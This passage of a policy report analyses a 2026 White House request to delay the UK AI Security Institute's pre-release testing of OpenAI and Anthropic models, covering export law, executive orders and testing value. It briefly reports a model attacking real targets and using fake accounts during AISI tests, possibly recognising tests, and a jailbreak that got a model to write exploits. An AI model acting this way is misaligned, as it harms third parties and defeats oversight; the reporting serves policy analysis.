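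Britain's own loss is harder to measure in days. In February 2026 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At that rate, capabilities would grow by about 15% during a four-week wait. That delay seems tolerable when progress follows the trend, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond it, and the government would most want early warning of sudden jumps like these. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending themselves. Four weeks is a long time for those organisations not to know that attackers may soon have a much better tool.

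### Whether AISI adds anything to CAISI

If the American tests found everything that AISI's would, the companies would lose little by making AISI wait. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2025, when both bodies worked on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. It first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them by combining them with a technique for hijacking the agent. AISI reported on the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI credits neither body with the other's discoveries.

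The UK institute and CAISI were doing different jobs, so this shows that dividing the work was productive, but not that CAISI would have missed the biological weaknesses if it had looked for them. CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released product, so its success doesn't show much about testing before launch. Anthropic's account doesn't help separate the two bodies' contributions, because it mostly credits "government red-teamers" in general.

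AISI's work on conduct in 2026 makes a better case. AISI itself found the Mythos 5 behaviour, then used what it learned to examine a rival company's model. CAISI could in principle do the same, and may have done so without publishing it. But a second tester would still be a useful check on the first, particularly when the results rest on ten attempts.

The institute can also challenge the company's interpretation. Anthropic and AISI agreed in October that newer models showed much less of the behaviour seen in Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI said it could not rule out that the models had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models, and a company has an interest in crediting its training.

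The main objection to two reviews is that they duplicate work. OpenAI had to build special configurations for AISI, and every extra tester needs engineers to answer its questions. OpenAI has argued that the US federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models through CAISI, because no single US state could match its expertise, resources and access. That argument is about American states, though, and is much less convincing against AISI, which has already shown its expertise.

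Testing together also reduces duplicated work, while testing in sequence keeps most of it and adds a delay. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with the British one in giving both companies feedback, according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that hosted the American institute. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the joint exercise that followed in December.

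A second objection is that every organisation holding an unprotected model is another place where something can go wrong. The July incident makes this hard to dismiss. Country News took it as a sign of lax safeguards around testing, and AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live and was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own that summer, so keeping models from AISI would not have eliminated the risk. US-first review would only postpone the added risk of AISI holding a model. To avoid it, the companies would have to refuse to give AISI any unprotected models, which would end the most useful part of its testing.

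AISI's limited staff and time are a more practical problem. After the incident, it stopped the related tests, cut off internal access to the most capable models and began checking old records for similar behaviour. It had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by early August, according to iTnews, and this work presumably took people away from new models. AISI's safer methods also have a drawback, since a model can more easily recognise a fully simulated internet as fake.

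More staff would not solve everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic saw the model's most worrying behaviour only after a 24-hour review, once its own staff were using it. It concludes that testing before release is necessary, but that most of the effort should go into staged releases and monitoring afterwards. If that is right, AISI needs continuing access after launch as well as an early start.

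## What the White House asked for and the case for testing in the US first

The White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic would delay AISI's access to new models rather than end it, but a delay without a time limit could last as long as the administration wanted. The administration cited security, and there is a reasonable argument for letting US agencies test some models first. That argument applies poorly to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was already selling the same model abroad with stricter safeguards.

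### The request and its sources

The story comes from three unnamed people. According to Reuters, Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan does not say whether that official confirmed that the request came from ONCD, so that detail may come only from Politico. The White House did not reply to either outlet. There is little reason to doubt that it made the request, since nobody is known to have denied the story and the senior official defended the policy to Politico.

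According to the official, the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official also said the US should go first "because they're American companies". The companies' nationality may explain why Washington gets a say but not why Britain should have to wait, so the case for US-first review depends on the security reason.

The reports leave it unclear when the wait would end. Politico reported that it would end once the US government had tested the model, which agencies can do in weeks. The official's reason suggests it would last until US systems are secure, and no government ever finishes securing its systems. The Straits Times, in its account of the October reversal, reported that the administration had asked the companies not to share new models with AISI "before release", which would rule out any pre-release testing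 by AISI. Politico's version is probably the most accurate, because Politico spoke to the official directly and The Straits Times was relaying the Telegraph.

Nobody has published the text of the request or reported when ONCD made it. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 suggests that some version of it existed by about 1 September.

It is also unclear which models the request covered. The official spoke of every new frontier model, while Kelly understood Politico to mean the models the two companies launched on 22 September. The reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic, but a policy for every frontier model would presumably also apply to Google, which develops leading models too.

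No one has reported a time limit on the US review. The closest thing to one is in the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, reviewing models in the US first follows the order's sequence. But no official is reported to have said that AISI counts, or that the 30 days applied to the September request.

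The reports don't name the agency that would do the testing. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but its independence has since come into question. In November its officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If a similar arrangement already existed in September, the White House could have both asked for the delay and influenced how long it lasted.

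### Whether the US had always gone first

The official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is false if the policy was that AISI should get no model before release, because AISI attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic launched it on 9 June. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

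Both cases are consistent with a policy that only required US agencies to go first, since the Americans may have finished before AISI began. There is no public timetable of the US testing of Astra to show whether they did.

The dates make it hard to believe that US agencies tested Fable 5 before AISI did. In early May the White House was still considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump signed the eventual order a week before Fable 5 came out. To go first, US agencies would have had to test the model and leave time for AISI to test it within that week, or follow the policy before the order existed.

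An informal review in May is possible, because CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. But three days after the launch, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak. The Next Web reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the administration to it. Reviewers can miss problems, but it seems more likely that the government was learning about the model after its release than that it had just finished testing it.

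The claim is even weaker for earlier models. CAISI and AISI were examining OpenAI's products at the same time in the summer of 2025, when Trump was also president. The administration was still meeting technology leaders on 4 August 2026 to finalise its review process, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The process was to cover only closed models, which developers control tightly and don't let the public download. So the policy can hardly be much older than June 2026, and "every new frontier model" may mean only a few releases.

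The policy may have been new in August or September, and the official may have exaggerated its age. That would fit the August meeting and explain why AISI had received earlier Anthropic models. It is harder to reconcile with Astra, which OpenAI launched two days after Mythos 5.1. ONCD would have had to reach Anthropic before it gave AISI its model, but reach OpenAI only after it had done so. This is possible, since the companies may have planned to supply AISI at different times, but it would be something of a coincidence.

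The administration may instead have had the policy all summer and applied it unevenly. US agencies may have finished with Astra sooner, or OpenAI may have interpreted the request more loosely. Anthropic also had more reason to be careful, since the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and effectively blacklisted it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse the government early access. Anthropic might have held Mythos 5.1 back even without much pressure.

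The policy may also have applied only to certain models. Under the June order, agencies set the threshold for a covered model with a classified test of hacking abilities. The administration seems to have used a similar standard when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the company and the administration both saw GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos. A threshold would explain why nobody objected when AISI tested less capable models, but it does little to explain what happened in September. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, so a threshold that covered Mythos 5.1 would probably have covered Astra too.

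The policy probably took shape over the summer and reached the two companies unevenly. By July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, was already describing the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Extending that control from customers to foreign testers would have been a fairly small step. An official could have sincerely described the result as existing policy, even if AISI saw it as a change.

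### The argument for US-first review

No official has publicly set out the argument in full. The stated reason seems to need four claims:

1. New models can find flaws in the systems the US government relies on.
2. The government should fix those flaws before others have the model.
3. Giving the model to an ally's testers makes an attack or accident noticeably more likely.
4. Making the ally wait costs little.

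There is good evidence that new models can find serious software flaws. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for an old version of Firefox in nearly every trial. The administration had also worried about such abilities for months before the dispute with Britain, so security was probably more than a pretext. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the June order set up a voluntary partnership between the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and repair software flaws. In the order, Trump also told agencies to prioritise defending national security, military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

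The best objection to this claim is that attackers can already use older models. Anthropic made a version of this objection in June, in response to a reported jailbreak. According to The Next Web, the jailbreak involved asking the model to read a codebase and identify flaws, and Anthropic said that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same and that defenders routinely used them for it. If so, holding back one more model protects little. But a more capable model may find flaws that older ones missed. It may also be much better at turning a flaw into a working attack, and a government can't know how much better until someone has tested it.

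RUSI worries that concern about the newest models can distract from basic weaknesses such as poor authentication and staff who fall for phishing. That is a fair criticism of a government that neglects the basics, but a weak reason to leave new models untested.

The claim about fixing flaws first is weaker, because testing a model does not repair anything. A tester usually measures the model on sample problems. To make US systems safer, somebody has to run the model on the code those systems use, confirm that the flaws are real, and write and install the fixes. The June order does envisage such repairs. But if the White House asked in September only that CAISI finish its evaluation first, AISI could have been waiting for an evaluation that left US systems no more secure.

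Even if agencies did use the time for repairs, they would often be repairing software that Britain uses too. Suppliers normally send fixes for widely used operating systems and browsers to customers everywhere. British testers could help find flaws in this software, so keeping the model from them might slow the repairs.

The reply is that some systems are unique to the United States, such as those that run its weapons. No supplier will issue a general update for them, and the US government would not want foreign testers looking for their flaws. A head start makes most sense for these systems. It's also natural for a government to protect its own systems first, and a British government with the leading developers on its territory might well ask for the same thing. These points support a head start for the agencies that run such systems, for as long as the repairs take, but they don't obviously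 support a delay while a different agency evaluates the model.

One striking incident supports the claim about exposure. In July, Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's tests. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI accepted that its own design choices had enabled this "to some degree". A US official could reasonably ask why Washington should let the institute run risky tests on an even newer model.

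However, US-first review would not have prevented that accident, because it happened well after the launch of Mythos 5, when even a full 30-day review would have been over. Better containment would have reduced the risk much more. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its cyber tests. The White House could have asked for further precautions without asking for a delay.

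Spies might also steal a model from AISI, or misuse the institute's access to it. Theft is probably a smaller risk than it sounds. In 2025 OpenAI had to switch off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts, which suggests that the testers were using models on OpenAI's own servers. If AISI still works this way, it has no copy of the weights to steal, and a company can cut off its access at any time. AISI might still leak a jailbreak or a working exploit that it had found, but an American tester might do the same.

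Anthropic had already let METR test Mythos 5.1 before release and given a set of US organisations access at launch, so adding one vetted government institute would have increased the exposure only slightly. The best counterargument is that Washington can inspect or prosecute an American organisation much more easily than it can a British government body. That difference is real, but a close ally could offer assurances instead, and the institute had been testing American models for two years.

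How much harm a delay does depends mostly on how long it is. If it left AISI too little time to help improve a model's safeguards, it would harm American customers as well as British ones, because both rely on the same safeguards.

The diplomatic harm is harder to judge. Most of the criticism dates from June and concerns the directive that suspended all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" of getting the world to adopt American AI. RUSI expected the directive to strengthen the push for home-grown models, and pointed to a British coalition, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, that had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

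Washington may not have found this very alarming. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), expected some foreign users to see Chinese models as an attractive back-up. But he also thought no other country was close enough to the US in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. The September request also imposed far less on foreigners than the June directive had, since it affected one testing body and no customers. A short wait would probably have done little harm to goodwill towards the US, but an indefinite one would have looked more like the June directive, especially since Washington had refused Britain's request for an exemption from it.

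The argument therefore supports a narrower policy than the one the official described. US agencies could reasonably get a short head start with models that are unusually good at hacking, provided they use that time to repair their own systems. Britain would need to know which models the policy covered and when the wait would end.

The public had neither piece of information in September. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the June order with the European Union's AI Office, which can also demand access to models, but only under published law. Some secrecy is understandable, since a detailed threshold might reveal which attacks the government fears most, but publishing a time limit would not reveal that.

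### What keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI protected

The administration's reasoning is hardest to reconcile with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic began selling it to the general public on 1 September, while AISI still lacked Mythos 5.1. Customers in the United Arab Emirates, for example, could use Fable 5.1 through a paid subscription or Anthropic's developer interface, according to tbreak (2026). The two products have identical weights, so people outside the US were already using the model that AISI lacked, though Fable 5.1 has stronger safeguards.

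The safeguards blocked penetration testing (trying to break into a system), writing exploits, and scanning binaries for flaws. Binaries are programs in the form a computer runs, and much commercial software comes only in that form. But Anthropic had relaxed the safeguards enough for Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write. Washington's June directive had suspended all foreign access over a technique for finding flaws in a codebase. Less than three months later, a foreign customer could openly ask Fable 5.1 to do much the same thing.

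Keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI therefore protected a limited set of abilities. British testers could not see how well the model turned flaws into working attacks or found flaws in software whose source code it couldn't read. These abilities are among the most dangerous a model can have, so the protection had some value, but it only kept them from one more group of vetted testers.

It did nothing about flaws in open-source software, which the US government also uses and which any Fable 5.1 customer could study. It also didn't protect against customers who got past the safeguards, who would have had roughly the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1 wherever they lived. The security of US systems thus depended partly on how well Fable 5.1's filters worked, and AISI had shown it was good at breaking such filters.

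AISI could still attack Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but without access to an unprotected version. Anthropic had paid Trajectory Labs to test the filters, which makes AISI's absence less serious, though AISI might have found something Trajectory Labs missed. In that case, keeping the model from AISI would have made American systems slightly less secure.

The timing is awkward for the administration too. If US agencies had finished testing Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, they had met the condition in Politico's report, and AISI could have had the model from that day. Yet de Zoete acknowledged later that month that AISI had not received it. If the agencies had not finished, the government had let Anthropic sell the same weights around the world before completing its own review.

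A defender of the policy could answer that the government was content for anyone to use the filtered model, but wanted the unfiltered one to stay in American hands until US systems were secure. This is coherent, and it fits Anthropic's statement that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. It would also mean that AISI was waiting for agencies to finish their repairs as well as for a test. That could have taken months, while private American organisations used the model and foreign customers used a filtered version of it.

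## How far a White House request binds an AI company

The White House's September request had no legal force. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI and Anthropic could have given AISI every new model without breaking US law. But in June, Anthropic did not agree to a different request from the administration and received an order backed by criminal penalties the same afternoon. Anyone answering the September request had to consider whether that could happen again and whether it would be lawful.

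### Requests, conditions and orders

A company that refuses a request breaks no rule, and the government cannot fine or sue it for refusing, though the company may lose goodwill. According to every published account, ONCD's approach in September was a request.

A condition of cooperation is attached to something the company wants, such as a contract or approval for a list of early customers. A company that refuses should lose only that benefit. Anthropic lost more earlier in the year, when the government blacklisted it for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Miami Herald's reprint of a Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

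A company that disobeys a legal order faces penalties. It can challenge the order in court, but it normally has to obey in the meantime. The June case shows that an administration can move quickly from asking to ordering.

### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch. These accounts make an American review before 9 June more likely than it would seem from the date of Trump's executive order alone, but they don't show that US agencies started before AISI did.

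Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's Andy Jassy reported this to White House officials, who sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. The government imposed controls only on Anthropic's models, although Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy had also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of models from every leading lab.

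On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

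Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to help. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic would do neither. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and that nobody had given it the details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic may have been willing to fix the safeguards but not to withdraw a product on evidence it hadn't seen.

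The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

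The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers.

### Anthropic's objections and the return of the models

Anthropic objected to the evidence, the standard and the procedure. It said the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. It also claimed that other models could find the same minor flaws, and later tested this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

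Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in that outcome. But the government has published nothing that contradicts the results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic says CAISI researchers also tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also argued that no developer could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. This seems right if the government meant to apply that standard consistently, because Anthropic doubts that anyone can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. A defender of the order could answer that Fable 5 deserved a stricter standard than other models, since anyone who fully defeated its safeguards would have Mythos 5. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's researchers had not come close to doing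 so.

The procedural objection doesn't depend on anyone's test results. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process. Four members of Congress from both parties raised similar concerns in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether he had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

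Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Other departments had not reviewed it, and he said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). So one department could impose the restriction alone, within hours and in private.

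On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

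### The four commitments of 30 June

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government:

- It would give designated US agencies expanded early access to models that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security. They could test the models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share its new safeguards for testing. Agencies would also see its reports on threats before publication.
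- It would set up teams to work on the government's priorities in AI security and supply computing power for government testing and research.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and testing.

The first commitment matters most for Britain, and it doesn't entitle US agencies to exclusive access or a head start over other testers. Anthropic could have kept it in September by giving Mythos 5.1 to CAISI and AISI on the same day. The company also hoped its work with Washington might become a template for global coordination, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out the best-funded foreign testing body.

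Anthropic had also made a less specific promise, which Lutnick noted in his letter of 26 June, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models. Nobody has published the details. A promise to cooperate on releases could easily cover discussing which foreign bodies receive a model first, and an official could have reminded Anthropic of it in September.

The September request was closer to a condition of cooperation for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic had made promises while negotiating the return of its main product, and the minister who restored that product could issue another order. No public evidence shows that the request was part of that deal, but Anthropic had good reason to treat the two as connected.

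### What the executive order of 2 June requires

Trump signed his executive order only ten days before the June letter, but the letter did not enforce it. The order creates duties for government agencies and gives developers options.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in May but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Sacks had reportedly warned him that voluntary reviews could become licensing in practice. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a 90-day window before release in the draft. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

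Much of the final text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the defence of government systems and the repair of software flaws, which the Treasury is to coordinate through a clearinghouse. Section 3 covers the testing of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the classified threshold for review. Developers do not have to take part, but they "would be able to" ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government an early look at it, and help choose the trusted partners who see it next.

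Section 3(c), the clause against turning this process into licensing, doesn't stop an agency from using powers it has under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the June controls a stark contradiction of the order. The controls did contradict the order's spirit, but they probably didn't breach its text, because Lutnick claimed authority under export law. Even if they had, a company could not have sued over the breach, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

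The order does not mention foreign governments, allied testers or AISI. Its stated purpose for giving trusted partners early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. That purpose fits a bank or an electricity company better than a foreign testing institute, although AISI could reasonably claim to promote secure innovation.

Even if AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order's sequence would make it wait at most 30 days, and only for a developer that had joined the framework. If AISI doesn't count, the order has no rule about it. Lending a model to a tester is also arguably not "releasing" it, in which case the sequence wouldn't apply even to a trusted partner. None of these readings forbids a company from giving AISI a model before launch or supports an indefinite wait.

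The order also does not give ONCD the authority to decide who receives a model. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency design the framework, and they only have to consult the National Cyber Director.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary process

OpenAI accepted a request from ONCD and the White House science office to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model's capabilities to the government for about a month when the request came. Sam Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it, according to Axios. They spoke 12 days after Lutnick signed the order against Anthropic.

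OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners".

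CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been unavailable for only a few days longer, but Anthropic had to withdraw it when customers were already using it.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official described the executive order correctly, but the statement is much harder to reconcile with the government approving individual customers, if Axios was right about that.

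Later in July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partner lists of their restricted cyber programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. In Constantin's account of the report, the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, the White House's new clearinghouse for software flaws. An official again replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

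Kessler was more candid at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. His answer is the best evidence that the June order was meant to influence other companies. The Center for American Progress had reason to call the process voluntary "in name only", at least for a model that officials considered dangerous.

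But fear of an order may not explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with the government, and a short delay may have seemed a reasonable concession.

### The unpublished framework

The administration could have made the companies' position clearer by publishing the framework that the June order called for. It showed a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies at a meeting on 4 August but decided to keep the document private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according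 to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

The public therefore cannot tell whether the trusted partners include allied governments. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) linked the complaints about secrecy to British fears that the US government alone would review frontier models.

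The secrecy also makes it harder to classify the September request. It was more likely a separate request than a reminder of a term on foreign testers that the companies had accepted in August. No report mentions such a term, and the senior official who defended the policy to Politico isn't reported to have cited one, though doing so could have strengthened the case. If the companies had accepted one, the White House was asking them to keep to an agreement, and by refusing they might have lost whatever the framework offered in return, such as a predictable review.

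### Whether AISI's access counts as an export

If OpenAI or Anthropic had refused in September, the administration could have sent another letter like Lutnick's. Its legality would have depended partly on what AISI would receive. Export law was written mainly for goods, software and technical information that move from one person to another, but a tester can use an AI model without possessing it.

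| What AISI would receive | Likely position under the rules as of mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights, kept in Britain | An export, though no standing rule is known to require a licence |
| Remote use of a model on the company's servers | Probably not an export, but the Commerce Department took the opposite view in June |
| Working exploits that the model writes during a test | Arguable |
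| Confidential technical details about the model or its safeguards | Possibly controlled, depending on what they reveal |

#### The powers Lutnick used

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

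The department has often used such "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This letter was broader. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

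Neither power is easy to apply to AISI. The military intelligence rule concerns countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, so the department would have to argue that a model might leak to one of them through a British government institute. The power over emerging technology has no such list, but the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick pointed out that the statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology for control. Kessler answered that is-informed letters don't necessarily need the usual review, but this doesn't settle whether the department could skip those steps when it also relied on the statute.

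#### Weights and remote use

The government would have the strongest case if a company sent AISI a copy of a model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, but the department would probably still need a new letter or rule. The Biden administration wrote a rule that covered weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.

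Remote use is different because the tester sends a prompt to the company's servers and gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it would be a considerable stretch to call this a "release" of the technology, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

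Many legislators seem to have shared that understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and the bill was still pending in June. The vote is only modest evidence that they thought the department lacked the power, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

The government's best reply is that developers can capture much of a model's value from its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. But people can also reverse-engineer source code from finished software, with difficulty, and the rules still don't treat showing finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The argument is particularly weak in AISI's case,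 because AISI has no rival model to train.

Another theory is that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers outputs that help with cyberattacks. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular outputs, and that there is only potential access to an answer until someone generates it. But the theory applies better to AISI than to most customers, because its testers try to get working exploits from models without safeguards. It might justify controls on those exploits, but hardly on all of AISI's tests.

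Testing before release also removes one defence, the exemption in § 734.7 of the regulations for software already widely available to the public. The essay describes this as a plausible argument for Fable 5, but a company could not use it for an unreleased model. AISI also often receives unpublished information about safeguards, and a document explaining how a model or its protections work looks more like traditional technical data than a chatbot's answer does. The government would still have to show that the particular information was subject to control.

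#### What remains unsettled

No court is known to have decided whether remote use of a model is an export. Anthropic criticised the order but complied at once. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

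AISI probably uses most models on the companies' own servers, so an order against its access would probably have rested on the weaker legal ground. That would have been little help to a company facing criminal penalties before any judge had ruled. A letter naming only AISI would also have been much easier to obey than the one in June, since the company could have cut off a single tester and kept selling to everyone else. A company that wanted to keep working with Britain could have refused the request and made the government issue a formal order, but it would have risked Lutnick again choosing one much broader than a ban on AISI's access.

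## What each company did and said

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, while OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. After Politico reported the White House request, neither company would discuss it, so any explanation of their conduct has to rely on launch documents, dates and unnamed sources.

### Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1

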